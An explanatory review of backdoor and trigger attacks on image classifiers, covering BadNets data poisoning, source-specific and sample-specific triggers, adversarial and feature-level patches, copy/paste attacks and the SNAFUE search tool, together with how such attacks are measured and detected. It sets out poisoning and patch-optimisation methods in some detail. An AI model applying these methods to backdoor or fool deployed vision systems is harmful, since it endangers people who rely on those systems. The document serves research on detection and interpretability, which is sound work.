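# Targeted and source-conditioned trigger attacks on image classifiers and their detection

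## What a trigger attack is and how it is measured

In a trigger attack, an attacker adds something to an image, called the trigger, to make a classifier give a wrong label that the attacker has chosen. The trigger may be a sticker on a road sign, a pair of glasses on a face, one bright pixel or a faint pattern across the whole image. Without it, the classifier works as usual. In the best-known example, a network classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but labels a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. Here "stop sign" is the source class, the true class of the image, and "speed limit" is the target class, the wrong label the attacker wants.

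Some triggers work on any image, while others work only on images of one class or on a single image. Most detectors look for triggers that work on any image, so they have difficulty detecting the narrower ones.

### The classifier

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns a probability for each class on its list. It labels the image with the most probable class. The classifier computes these probabilities through several layers of arithmetic. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights in these layers until the classifier's outputs on a large set of labelled images match the labels as closely as possible.

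Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Demon in the Variant*, write the classifier as F(x) = Softmax(L(R(x))). R(x) is the representation, the vector of activations in the layer just before the output layer. L turns that vector into one raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Two images can get the same label from quite different representations. For example, a stop sign with a sticker and a genuine speed-limit sign may both be classified as "speed limit" even though their representations are far apart. Several detectors depend on this difference.

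### Two routes to a trigger

An attacker can search for a pattern that fools a normally trained model. The search is usually an optimisation that repeatedly adjusts a pattern to raise the probability of the target class. Such attacks include feature-level adversaries, which come from optimising inside an image generator, and universal adversarial patches, which are single patterns that mislead a model on almost any image. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, call such a patch a "ghost" backdoor because it acts like a planted trigger even though nobody has tampered with the model.

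An attacker can instead plant the trigger during training. The model then learns a link between the trigger and the target class along with its ordinary task. This link is called a backdoor, or trojan. Gao and colleagues trace neural-network backdoors back to 2013, but interest in them grew sharply in 2017. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered a user who lacks the computing power to train a network and outsources the training. The user specifies the architecture and accepts the finished network if it is accurate enough on held-out images. A dishonest trainer therefore has to make the network misclassify triggered images while keeping it accurate on clean ones, and can do so only through the weights. Gu and colleagues did this by poisoning the training data. They copied some of the training images, added the trigger to the copies, gave them the label the attacker wanted,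 and trained the network on the originals and copies together.

The first test used MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner as the trigger. It covered all 90 ordered pairs of source and target digit. The attack was least successful at making the network read ones as fives, but even then the network gave the attacker's label to all but 0.09% of the triggered images. The error on clean digits was never more than 0.17 percentage points above the 0.5% of a network trained without the attack, so a user checking accuracy would have noticed nothing wrong.

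Gu and colleagues then backdoored a network that sorts American road signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. They trained three versions, with a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, and these classified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The backdoors were less well hidden than with the digits. The network without a backdoor had an average accuracy of 90.0%, and two of the backdoored networks stayed within a percentage point of that. The one with the bomb trigger fell to 87.1%, and its accuracy on clean speed-limit signs was 76.3%, compared with 88.3% without the backdoor. A user who checked each class separately might well have noticed that drop.

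Corrupting the training mainly lets the attacker choose the trigger freely. Gu, Liu and colleagues point out in the 2019 journal version of *BadNets* that someone attacking an honest network has to find a sticker pattern that works, whereas every sticker they tried to plant succeeded. Gao and colleagues add that planted triggers usually have a much higher success rate than universal patches, especially when the attacker wants one particular wrong label. But an attacker who searches for a working pattern needs no access to the training. Because honest models also have working triggers, finding one in a model does not prove that anyone planted it.

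### Stamping a trigger on an image

Tang and colleagues describe the act of adding a trigger with a short formula, here in plain letters:

A(x) = (1 − k)·x + k·d

x is the original image, d is the pattern, and k is the mask, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for each pixel. The formula applies to each pixel separately. Suppose brightness runs from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a pixel has brightness 0.2 in the original image and 1 in the pattern. If k = 0, the pixel stays at 0.2. If k = 1, the pattern replaces it entirely and it becomes 1. If k = 0.3, the two blend to give 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.44.

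In the single-pixel attack on MNIST, k is 1 at one position in a corner and 0 at the other 783. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is always dark in the original digits, so that no clean image would carry the trigger by accident. For a faint watermark over the whole image, k is small everywhere. Trigger inversion, a common detection method, treats k and d as unknowns and searches for a small pattern that makes the classifier assign images to a given class.

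The formula does not cover some attacks, which warp the image slightly without blending anything in. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, a survey by Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), therefore uses a general operation T(x; τ), where τ stands for the trigger's settings.

### How narrowly an attacker can aim

A universal trigger works on images of any class. Gao and colleagues call it class-agnostic and observed in 2020 that most attacks and countermeasures focused on it.

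A source-specific trigger is also one fixed pattern, but it works only on images of one or a few classes. Tang and colleagues give the example of a face-recognition system that identifies a crooked system administrator as the CEO when he carries the trigger, but still correctly identifies anyone else who carries it. The stamping formula does not distinguish a source-specific trigger from a universal one, because the two may have exactly the same mask and pattern and differ only in how the model responds to them.

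A sample-specific trigger changes from image to image, so k and d depend on x. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) encodes a string chosen by the attacker into each image as invisible noise, and the noise differs each time. A defender cannot copy the trigger from one image and test it on another, but the attack can still succeed on images of every class.

The narrowest attacks target a single image. In an ordinary adversarial example, the attacker computes a small perturbation for that image. Abbasi and colleagues describe a poisoning version, the "feature-collision" attack, in which the attacker adds to the training set correctly labelled images whose representations match that of the target image. The trained model then puts the target image in their class, and the image does not need a visible trigger.

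All of these are source-conditioned attacks except the universal one.

### Measuring an attack

Clean accuracy is the share of test images without the trigger that the model labels correctly. A backdoored model should have about the same clean accuracy as a model without the backdoor. In *SoK*, a large comparison of backdoor settings, Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) report the difference between the two accuracies as the clean accuracy drop.

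The attack success rate is the share of triggered source images that the model assigns to the target class. Papers differ in which images they count. Abbasi and colleagues use the whole test set in their formula. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) excludes images that already belong to the target class, since giving them the target label is correct. Tang and colleagues count only images from the source classes and call the result the targeted misclassification rate.

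For a universal trigger the choice hardly matters. For a source-specific one it matters enormously, as a little arithmetic shows. Take ten equally common classes, one of them the source and another the target, and a model that makes no mistakes on clean images:

| Trigger | Success rate, all test images | Success rate, target class left out | Success rate, source class only | Off-source rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
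| Has no effect | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Perfect universal trigger | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Perfect source-specific trigger | 20% | 11% | 100% | 0% |

A source-specific attack that works perfectly scores only 11% or 20% on the usual success-rate formulas, which makes it look like a failure. Its success is visible only in the rate for source-class images.

The last column is the off-source rate, the share of triggered images from outside the source class that are also classified as the target class (again leaving out the target class's own images). It measures how well the attacker has confined the trigger to the source class. BadNets does not report this rate for its attacks on a single source class. It gives results only for triggered images of that class, so readers can't tell whether a warning sign with a yellow square would also have been classified as a speed-limit sign.

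Taking the poisoned images from one class does not by itself produce a source-specific trigger, one that works only on images from that class. Tang and colleagues poisoned a set of German traffic signs with 200 triggered images, 0.5% of the data, all from one class. The trained model assigned 99.6% of triggered images from that class to the target class, but it also assigned 54.6% of triggered images across all 43 classes to that target. Using ten times as many poisoned images, still from one class, raised the overall figure to 67.1%. To make the trigger source-specific, the attacker has to do something more, such as adding cover images, which carry the trigger but keep their correct labels.

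### Terms with more than one meaning

"False positive rate" has at least three meanings in this literature. *CASSOCK* (2022), a paper on source-specific backdoors, uses it for the off-source rate, which is the share of triggered images from non-source classes that the model assigns to the target class. *One-to-Multiple Clean-Label Image Camouflage (OmClic) based Backdoor Attack on Deep Learning* (2023) calls this rate the "non-source class ASR" (attack success rate). *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024) calls it the "suspicion rate" and uses "false positive rate" for the share of source-class images that fool the model when they carry an object that only resembles the trigger.

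In work on detection, the false positive rate has a different meaning: the share of clean items that a detector wrongly flags. A low rate is therefore good for the defender, whereas in *CASSOCK* it is good for the attacker. The items counted also vary between detectors. *Universal Detection of Backdoor Attacks via Density-based Clustering and Centroids Analysis* (2023) counts benign training images, while a detector that judges whole models would count clean models.

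The abbreviation "SSBA" has two meanings in papers about backdoors that are hard to detect. In *CASSOCK* and the OmClic paper it stands for source-specific backdoor attack. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, and in Abad and colleagues, it stands for sample-specific backdoor attack. The difference matters to a defender because a source-specific trigger is one reusable pattern, which a detector could in principle reconstruct if it tried the right class of images, while a sample-specific attack has no single pattern to reconstruct. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Isolate Trigger*, list SSBAs among the attacks their detector withstands, they mean a source-specific version of BadNets, so their result doesn't show whether the detector works against triggers that change with every image.

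### What a defender can inspect

A defender can look for a trigger attack in the training data, the finished model, or the images the model receives in use. Which of these the defender can inspect depends largely on who trained the model.

Inspecting the training data for poisoned images requires access to the data and usually to a model trained on it, because poisoned images often stand out in the model's internal representation even when they look normal to a person. Tang and colleagues also assume a small set of images known to be clean, between 1% and 10% of the size of the training set. Someone who downloads a finished model normally lacks the training data. Inspecting the data also does not help if the attacker changed the model's weights directly without altering the data.

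To inspect the model, a defender needs its weights, or at least the ability to send it images and see its outputs, and generally some clean images. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, note that inspection is done only once but often requires expertise and heavy computing. Sun and colleagues timed Neural Cleanse, a detector that tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class. It took 2.32 seconds per sample for ten digits, 74.84 for 43 traffic signs and 249.69 for the faces of 83 celebrities, though the last task also involved larger images and a much larger network.

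Checking incoming images requires no training data and sometimes no access to the model's weights. The check works with actual triggered images, and it can also catch attacks that begin after deployment. Gao and colleagues describe attackers who corrupt a deployed model's weights in memory, which no check made before deployment can detect. But checking incoming images slows the system down, because the check has to run on every image, often several times on altered copies. It will also block some images that have no trigger.

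On present evidence, none of the three is enough alone. Abbasi and colleagues find that many established tools for filtering data and reconstructing triggers work against reusable patches but struggle with triggers that change with the image, and they recommend layered defences. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which concludes a US government research programme on the subject, also stresses redundant defences. The programme began with detecting trojans in models and later shifted more effort to mitigating them.

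Source-specific triggers are still somewhat overlooked. The survey by Abbasi and colleagues classifies attacks by when the attacker intervenes, the trigger's appearance, how the poisoned images are labelled, the backdoor's location in the network and the model's task, but not by the source classes on which a trigger works. Qiu and colleagues judged in 2022 that most countermeasures, including Neural Cleanse, were ineffective against source-specific backdoors.

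## Building triggers from recognisable features

Attackers search trained models for triggers that work, and some researchers run the same search to learn which features a model associates with the target class. If a trigger contains something recognisable, such as stripes or coloured balls, the researchers may be able to identify those features and then check their guess with photographs of real objects.

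### The adversarial patch

Work on building triggers from recognisable features grew out of *Adversarial Patch* (Brown, Mané and colleagues, 2017), which tested a printed sticker on VGG16, a widely used image classifier. VGG16 labelled a photo of a banana and a notebook on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. With the sticker also on the table, it labelled the scene "toaster" with 99% confidence.

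They found the pattern on the sticker by optimisation, looking for the patch p that maximises

E[ log P(target | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

The operator A applies a transformation t to the patch, such as a rotation or a change of size, and places it on image x at location l. P is the probability that the classifier then gives to the target class, and E is the average over random images, locations and transformations. At each step, the algorithm places the patch on some images at random, calculates how a small change to each patch pixel would affect the probability of the target class, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. This calculation requires the classifier's weights. Because the average covers many images, the patch's effect cannot depend on a particular scene, which makes the patch a universal trigger.

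Brown and colleagues tested their patches at various sizes, each on 400 randomly chosen photos from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which did much worse. They believe the patch works because each training photo has only one label, even if it shows several objects. The network therefore has to learn which object is the most salient, and the patch is more salient than any real object. They did not test this explanation separately.

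People can learn very little about the network from looking at such a patch. In *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021) trained one to make a network classify bees as flies, and got fine, busy patterns without any coherent object. The patch proves that the network has a weakness, but nobody could describe the weakness in words or reproduce it with something else. Recognisable features can fool a classifier too. The mimic octopus imitates the banding of a sea snake, and ResNet50, the network that Casper and colleagues mainly studied, classifies a photo of the octopus as a sea snake.

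### Searching inside an image generator

To get triggers with recognisable content, Casper and colleagues used BigGAN, a network that generates realistic pictures of a given class from random numbers. BigGAN builds each picture over several layers, whose activations are called latents. The search adjusts these latents instead of individual pixels, because changing them alters the picture's colours, textures and shapes. The resulting triggers are called feature-level adversaries. Other researchers had already used generators in this way, but only to attack small classifiers trained on simple datasets of digits, clothes or faces.

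The optimiser looks for the change δ in the latents that minimises

E[ CE(C(A(x, δ, t, l)), target) + R(A(x, δ, t, l)) ]

C is the classifier under attack, and A now stands for the whole process of generating the feature and inserting it into the image. CE is the cross-entropy, which here is minus the logarithm of the probability that C gives to the target class. This loss is 4.6 at a probability of 1%, 0.69 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%, so it falls most when the optimiser improves the trigger on images where it works badly. As before, E is the average over source images, transformations and (for triggers that can move) locations.

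R penalises triggers with an unwanted appearance. In its full form it is

R(a) = λ1·TV(a) + λ2·G(P(a)) + λ3·H(C′(P(a))) − λ4·CE(C′(P(a)), target)

Here a is the attacked image, and P(a) is the trigger cut out of it and enlarged, so that these terms depend only on the trigger. C′ may be the classifier under attack or a different one. The experimenter sets the weights λ.

- TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, which discourages grainy patterns. It is the only one of these terms in the basic version of the attack.
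- G penalises a trigger that looks fake to BigGAN's discriminator, a second network trained to tell generated pictures from real ones.
- H is the entropy of the probabilities from C′. It is low when C′ puts nearly all its confidence in one class, so this term favours triggers that look like one definite thing.
- The last term has a minus sign. The total falls as C′ becomes less inclined to put the trigger in the target class, so the optimiser avoids simply drawing a small picture of the target.

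Casper and colleagues call triggers made with the last three terms "disguised". These triggers are meant to help people discover which realistic features other than the target itself cause a mistake, and the optimisation determines what each trigger looks like instead of the target. For C′, the researchers used adversarially trained versions of ResNet50 because this made the triggers easier to interpret.

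Casper and colleagues tried several ways of putting the feature into an image. In a patch attack, BigGAN generates a small square picture that covers a sixteenth of the source photo and can go anywhere in it. A region attack starts from a picture that BigGAN has generated, replaces the latents in one square area of one layer, and runs the remaining layers to finish the picture. The feature blends into its surroundings but cannot be moved. A generalised patch is cut from a picture made by a region attack and can be laid over any other image. To find the patch's shape, they compared the picture with and without the change, smoothed the differences, and kept the tenth of the pixels that differed most. They limited the change to an eighth of the image for both the region and generalised-patch attacks. Square patches generally worked best.

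### How well the generated triggers work

The main test compared the full patch search with six versions that lacked one or more of its parts. For each version, Casper and colleagues generated universal patches for random target classes until they had 250 that ResNet50 did not assign to the target class when shown alone. They then measured the average confidence in the target class over 100 source images per patch. The version without a generator or any disguise terms, which amounts to the method of Brown and colleagues, was the least effective at fooling the network. The comparison may be a little unfair to that version, since every version kept the penalty on grainy patterns, which pixel-level patches tend to use.

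Casper and colleagues also pasted in ordinary photos of the target class, shrunk to fit. These produced a mean confidence in the target class of only 0.0024, and crops from the centre of such photos produced 0.0018. Confidence spread evenly over 1,000 classes would be 0.001 each. On average, then, a small picture of the target has almost no effect, so a trigger that works must do more than show the target class.

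It is harder to judge how well the patches are disguised, because the test described above only measures whether the network recognises the target in them. To estimate how realistic the patches would look to people, Casper and colleagues used the confidence of another network, Inception-v3. By this measure, the full version and the version without the discriminator term did best, so that term may be unnecessary. They also describe a patch aimed at "pufferfish" that clearly shows a crane (the bird), and the network classifies it as a crane at full size. But the crane has something of a pufferfish's colouring and pattern. When the patch is shrunk and pasted into a scene, it may lose the details that make it a crane and keep the ones that suggest a pufferfish. The optimisation favours such patches because the loss rewards triggers that look like the target to C when small but not to C′ when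 enlarged.

To test whether the triggers still work when printed, Casper and colleagues generated 100 more disguised patches, picked the ten with the highest confidence in digital tests, and photographed each printed patch beside nine objects, including a banana, a backpack and a pair of sunglasses. ResNet50 had classified all nine objects correctly without a patch. Over the 90 photos, its mean confidence in the target class was 0.312 (standard deviation 0.318). The patches had lost less than half of their digital effectiveness, but a spread as large as the mean suggests that they worked very well in some photos and hardly at all in others. The result also covers only the best ten of 100 patches, and the 90 measurements are not independent because each patch appears in nine photos.

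Triggers were weaker when Casper and colleagues made them without access to ResNet50's weights, training them on a group of other networks instead. Many failed on ResNet50, though a sizeable fraction reached a mean confidence above 0.1. Retraining was a partial remedy. For five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger, they treated a network as a two-way classifier and retrained it on 1,024 images, half of which carried triggers. Its accuracy rose by 42 percentage points on average, and by 60 for patches.

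### The source images shape the trigger

The experimenter chooses which source images to average the loss over. A trigger optimised on images from every class has to work whatever else is in the picture, while one optimised only on photos of bees can rely on features those photos already contain.

Casper and colleagues show this with two attacks that share the target "fly". With bees as the source images, the generated features included coloured circles, which reminded them of traffic lights. With traffic lights as the source images, the features looked different and led them to paste in bees. A natural reading is that the optimiser adds what the source image lacks, since a bee picture already contains an insect and a traffic light picture already contains coloured discs. The evidence is a visual comparison of a few examples, with no measurement of how much the features differ.

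Narrowing the set of source images can also make an attack feasible when a universal one is too difficult. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues describe "channel" attacks, which change a quarter of the channels in a generator layer across the whole picture, altering its texture. They found universal channel attacks difficult to create and single-image attacks very easy, so they settled for attacks that cover all generated images of one source class. They show the best five of 16 such attacks.

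As with planted triggers, building a trigger with images of only one source class does not confine its effect to that class. Casper and colleagues do not report how often their triggers work on images from other classes.

### Testing a feature with real objects

Casper and colleagues wanted a way to test the hypotheses that generated features suggest about what a network has learned. One of their hypotheses is "bee features plus colorful balls implies a fly". If that is right, adding a real object with colourful balls to an image of a bee should make the network classify it as a fly, even though the object's pixels were not optimised.

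To build a copy/paste attack, the researchers first choose a source class and a target class. They generate triggers for that pair using the basic loss, without the disguise terms, and look through them for anything that resembles a natural object. They then paste photos of that object into photos of the source class and check how the network classifies the results. In the best-known case, ResNet50 classified a photo as a bee with 55% confidence, then as a fly with 97% confidence after they pasted in a traffic light. In another, the generated triggers contained blue patches, so they pasted blue objects into photos of Indian elephants, which the network then classified as African elephants.

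Casper and colleagues asked whether feature visualisation, a simpler tool, would have suggested the same objects. It optimises a picture to raise the output for one class, without starting from a source image. They made and inspected six such pictures for each class. Those for "fly" contained little that resembled a traffic light, and those for "African elephant" were no bluer than those for "Indian elephant".

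A toy calculation shows why this might happen. Suppose the network's last layer adds up evidence, with a trunk adding 5 points to the scores for both "African elephant" and "Indian elephant", and blue surroundings adding 1 point to the African score only. A search for whatever raises the African score will mostly draw trunks. But pasting another trunk into a photo of an Indian elephant raises both scores equally, so the label stays the same. Adding blue can change the label because it raises the African score relative to the Indian one. A search that starts from photos of Indian elephants is therefore rewarded for adding blue rather than trunks.

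The comparison is weak evidence because Casper and colleagues made it themselves, by eye, on a handful of pictures, already knowing which features they were looking for. Feature visualisation is also adequate for simpler questions. Casper and colleagues used their triggers to show that the network connects barber-pole stripes with "barbershop" and a particular type of skin with "bikini", and they say that feature visualisation could have found such links too.

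### Earlier attacks made by hand

Copy/paste attacks are older than feature-level adversaries. In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) mapped the features inside InceptionV1, another ImageNet classifier. They took one activation vector from each of a million images, arranged the vectors so that similar ones lay close together, divided the map into a grid, and used feature visualisation to draw a picture of the average vector in each cell. By estimating how much each cell contributed to two similar classes, they could see what separated the classes in the network.

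One of the features that distinguished "grey whale" from "great white shark" looked like the red stitching on a baseball. The network apparently used the same detector for the stitching and for a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. Carter and colleagues pasted a small baseball into a photo of a grey whale, and the label changed to "great white shark". With a larger ball, the label became "baseball". A similar comparison suggested that the network used its steam-locomotive detector to recognise scuba divers' air tanks. Pasting noodles into a photo of a frying pan pushed the label towards "wok", though less effectively.

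Carter and colleagues also tested the idea on a larger scale than the later papers on hand-made attacks. For each pair of classes, they tried ten patches on 1,000 training images of the source class, and the patches changed the label to the target class in about two out of five images. When they chose the best corner and size for each image, the success rate rose to about one in two. They point out that optimised adversarial patches work much more reliably, that not every pair of classes yields such an attack, and that they tried only one model.

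In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, Mu and Andreas (2020) described each of the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network with a logical formula built from labelled concepts. One neuron, for example, responds to "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". They scored each formula by dividing the area where the neuron is active and the formula holds by the area where either is true, so a perfect description would score 1. Single concepts scored 0.059 on average and formulas of up to ten concepts scored 0.099, so even the long formulas fit the neurons only loosely.

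Mu and Andreas could nonetheless use the formulas to fool the network. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the class "swimming hole", so they made the water in a photo blue, and the label changed to "grotto". The same edit fooled several other networks trained on the same photos, which suggests that the link comes from the training data. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the label to "clean room", but not in every network, so this link may be a quirk of one model. The igloo worked fairly reliably at different sizes and positions, but a street pasted in to produce "fire escape" did not.

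Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, replaced the formulas with automatic captions. They reasoned that a neuron whose caption mentions very different things, such as animals and vehicles, might cause mistakes, and they tested this on three photos. In one, a pasted military vehicle made the network predict "amphibian", which is ImageNet's class for amphibious vehicles. They describe it as an animal class unrelated to the vehicle. The prediction was reasonable, so the example is better evidence that people easily misread a network's associations than that this network had a strange one.

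Both neuron-based methods start with a neuron and then identify which classes it can be used to confuse. An attacker who has already chosen a source and a target class can't easily use them, whereas feature-level adversaries start from that pair.

### Later tools for the same purpose

People can also draw readable triggers. In *Adversarial Doodles*, Nara and Matsui (2023) optimised thin black curves to fool a convolutional network, ResNet-50, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/32, which divides the image into small squares and processes them together. Unlike the attacks above, this one succeeds if the network gives any wrong label. The search randomly shifts and distorts the curves so that an imprecise hand-drawn copy will still work. With three curves, it found a working doodle for 247 of 400 images on ResNet-50 and 171 of 400 on the transformer. Twenty volunteers copied these doodles by hand,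 and 208 of the copies still fooled ResNet-50 and 131 still fooled the transformer.

Some of the doodles suggested general rules. For example, three small circles drawn on a helicopter made ResNet-50 classify it as an aeroplane, and Nara and Matsui got the same result when they drew the circles on other helicopter photos. They illustrate these rules with examples but give no success rates. At most 27% of the doodles that fooled one network also fooled the other.

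*UNBOX* (2026) does not need the classifier's weights. It generates images from a text prompt and refines the prompt using only the probabilities that the classifier returns, so the prompt comes to describe whatever the classifier responds to most. For "daisy", this showed that the classifier relied on background vegetation instead of the flower's shape. An auditor gets words as well as images, which removes some of the guesswork. But like feature visualisation, the method searches for whatever raises the probability of one class, so it could miss features that matter only in combination with a particular source class.

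A different kind of tool shows which part of an image is responsible for a label. Many convolutional networks compute an activation vector r for each of N locations, average the vectors, and apply a linear layer L to the average. Because L is linear,

L((r1 + … + rN)/N) = (L(r1) + … + L(rN))/N

The score for the whole image is therefore exactly the average of scores computed separately for each location. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) uses this to produce a map of class scores, and suggests that such maps could isolate the small area that drives an attack. If the final stage is nonlinear, the map is no longer an exact breakdown of the score. In vision transformers, applying the classifier to the vectors for individual squares can also reveal local evidence for a class.

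### From a working trigger to a learned association

Casper and colleagues hold that a feature's ability to fool the network suggests that the network associates the feature, in the context of the source image, with the target class. The approach depends on this inference, but a successful trigger could have several other explanations.

A generated patch may fool the network through a faint pattern that nobody notices, rather than through a recognisable feature such as coloured circles. Casper and colleagues raise this possibility themselves and call such patterns hidden motifs. Copy/paste attacks are good evidence against this explanation, because an ordinary photo of a traffic light is unlikely to contain the same pattern by chance.

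A chance success becomes more likely if someone tries many photos and keeps the best. For most of their attacks, Casper and colleagues tried up to ten natural patches. If a photo of any random object had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten would work would be 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. They also show only the six source images, out of 50, on which the pasted object most raised the classifier's confidence in the target class, and their averages cover only those six. Readers can't tell how well the traffic light worked on the other 44 bee images.

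There are also few examples. In *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, which automates the search with a method called SNAFUE, Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022) knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers in all earlier work. They count the attempt to turn traffic lights into flies as a failure. Of the nine, three came from Carter and colleagues, three from Hernandez and colleagues (each on a single image), and three from Casper and colleagues. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), which tests whether such tools help people identify planted triggers, calls the earlier attacks "simple proofs of concept".

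A pasted object may also change the label by hiding the part of the picture that identified the source class, whatever the object is. In one of Nara and Matsui's doodle examples, the network classified a crab as an ant after the curves hid the part of the crab it had previously relied on. According to a map of the areas that influenced the decision, the network now relied on one of the crab's legs, which looks like an ant's leg. The doodle revealed an association between crab legs and ants, but the doodle's shape did not cause the change of label.

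Carter and colleagues guarded against this by comparing each object with a patch of random noise. This is a sensible control, but even a plain mask can count as evidence for a class. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* gives a preliminary example from a photo of a garden spider in its web. After image-editing software had removed the spider, the network correctly classified the background as "spider web". Masking the spider's former position in the edited image caused the network to classify parts of the background as "garden spider" instead.

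Position matters too. Wei, Guo and Yu (2021), in *Adversarial Sticker*, fooled classifiers with ordinary stickers by searching only for the position and angle at which to paste them. If a cartoon sticker changes a label after such a search, this does not show that the network associates cartoons with the new class, because the search tries many positions and keeps the best. Success at random positions would be better evidence of an association.

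Even if the object is responsible, people have to guess which of its properties matters. A traffic light has round shapes, bright colours, a dark case and a vertical arrangement. Pasting in coloured balls without a case, or a traffic light in black and white, would help separate these properties. Mu and Andreas warn against treating explanations of neurons as causal proof that a model has learned a concept, or the lack of an explanation as proof that it has not.

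The bee and the traffic light support a modest claim: on some photos of bees, adding this object makes ResNet50 answer "fly".

 A stronger claim would need an object chosen in advance, results on every source image and a control patch of the same size.

Researchers can study a genuine association by creating one. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) does this with a small network that distinguishes dogs, ships and cars. The experimenters put a coloured square in the corner of some training images of dogs, varying the share from none to all in 17 steps, and trained a new network each time. As the share rose, the networks made more mistakes on ships with the square and on dogs without it. Copy/paste attacks test only for the first effect, mistakes caused by adding the feature. The second effect shows that a network has come to depend on the feature to recognise the class.

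## Finding natural triggers for a chosen source class automatically

Hand-made copy/paste attacks rely on a person to guess which object might work, find a photo of it and test it. In their 2022 paper, Casper and colleagues automated most of this work with a program called SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings). The user names a source class and a target class, and the program returns ten ordinary photos that, when pasted into pictures of the source class, push the classifier towards the target class. A person then works out what the ten photos have in common.

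### How SNAFUE works

Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on a ResNet18, a smaller version of ResNet50, trained on ImageNet. For each pair of classes, the program first uses BigGAN to train 30 feature-level adversaries. Each is a small synthetic patch that should push the network's classification of any source-class photo towards the target class, wherever the patch is placed. The program keeps the ten most effective patches.

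It then looks for natural images that the network represents similarly to the ten synthetic patches. It passes the patches and a large pool of candidate images through the network individually and records their representations. Comparing these representations is sensible because ResNet18's class scores are averages over locations in the image. A pasted patch therefore affects the scores roughly in proportion to its area, and two patches with similar representations should push the scores in similar directions.

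Some activations vary a lot among the ten synthetic patches, which suggests that they have little to do with the attack. The program gives activation j the weight

w_j = 1 − cv_j, or 0 if cv_j is greater than 1

where cv_j is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of that activation across the ten patches divided by its mean. An activation with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75. One with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gets no weight at all.

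The program also weights each synthetic patch i by its success:

h_i = (δ_i − δ_min) / (δ_max − δ_min)

Here δ_i is the average amount by which the patch raises the network's confidence in the target class. The best patch gets a weight of 1 and the worst gets 0.

The program compares candidates with the synthetic patches by cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction and ignores their lengths. The second weighting multiplies a patch's whole vector by one number, such as 0.3 or 0.9, which does not change its direction. As printed, the formula therefore only removes the worst patch, whose vector becomes all zeros. The weights on individual activations do change the direction, so they affect the search.

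SNAFUE takes the 300 candidates most similar to any of the synthetic patches. It leaves out candidates for which the target class is among the network's ten most probable labels, since a picture of the target would not be an interesting trigger. It then pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photos of the source class and keeps the ten candidates that most increase the network's confidence in the target class.

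Using representations to choose which candidates to test saves a great deal of computing. Pasting all 265,457 candidates into 50 photos each would take about 13.3 million passes through the network for one pair of classes, whereas testing 300 takes 15,000. Computing the representations takes one more pass per candidate, but the program can reuse them for every pair. Most of the running time goes on the synthetic patches. Each takes 64 batches of 32 insertions, so 30 patches take 61,440 insertions, and the program must also backpropagate through the network and the generator after each batch to adjust the patch.

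The size of the pool is slightly uncertain. Casper and colleagues list 50,000 images from ImageNet's validation set, 100,000 from TinyImageNet, 57,500 from a catalogue of surfaces and materials, 37,953 from the Broden collection, and four images of planted triggers from another experiment. These add up to 245,457, exactly 20,000 fewer than their stated total. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, which describes SNAFUE again in an appendix, repeats the larger total. With the smaller pool, the full search would still take 12.3 million passes.

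### What the search found

Casper and colleagues define a patch's success rate as the share of source photos that the network labels as the target class with the patch, minus the share it labels that way without the patch. If the network labels 58% of the patched photos as the target and 8% of the originals, the success rate is 50%. The subtraction matters because most of their tests use classes that the network already tends to confuse.

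SNAFUE's developers first tested it on the nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers that they knew from earlier work. They gave it the source and target classes but no hint about which objects had worked. SNAFUE found successful patches for all nine pairs. Most showed features similar to those people had picked, but it also found some that nobody had reported. The test shows that a program can find triggers that people previously had to guess, at least for class pairs already shown to be vulnerable. For the three attacks by Hernandez and colleagues, SNAFUE used the same single photos as they had.

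A much larger test covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes. It paired each class with the five others that the network most confused it with, which gave 5,000 pairs and 50,000 natural patches. Some of the results are easy to describe. Cats make the network classify envelopes as cartons and photocopiers as printers. Young children make it classify a tandem bicycle as a tricycle. Black and white birds push it towards "killer whale", parallel lines towards "spatula", and red or orange cars towards "fiddler crab".

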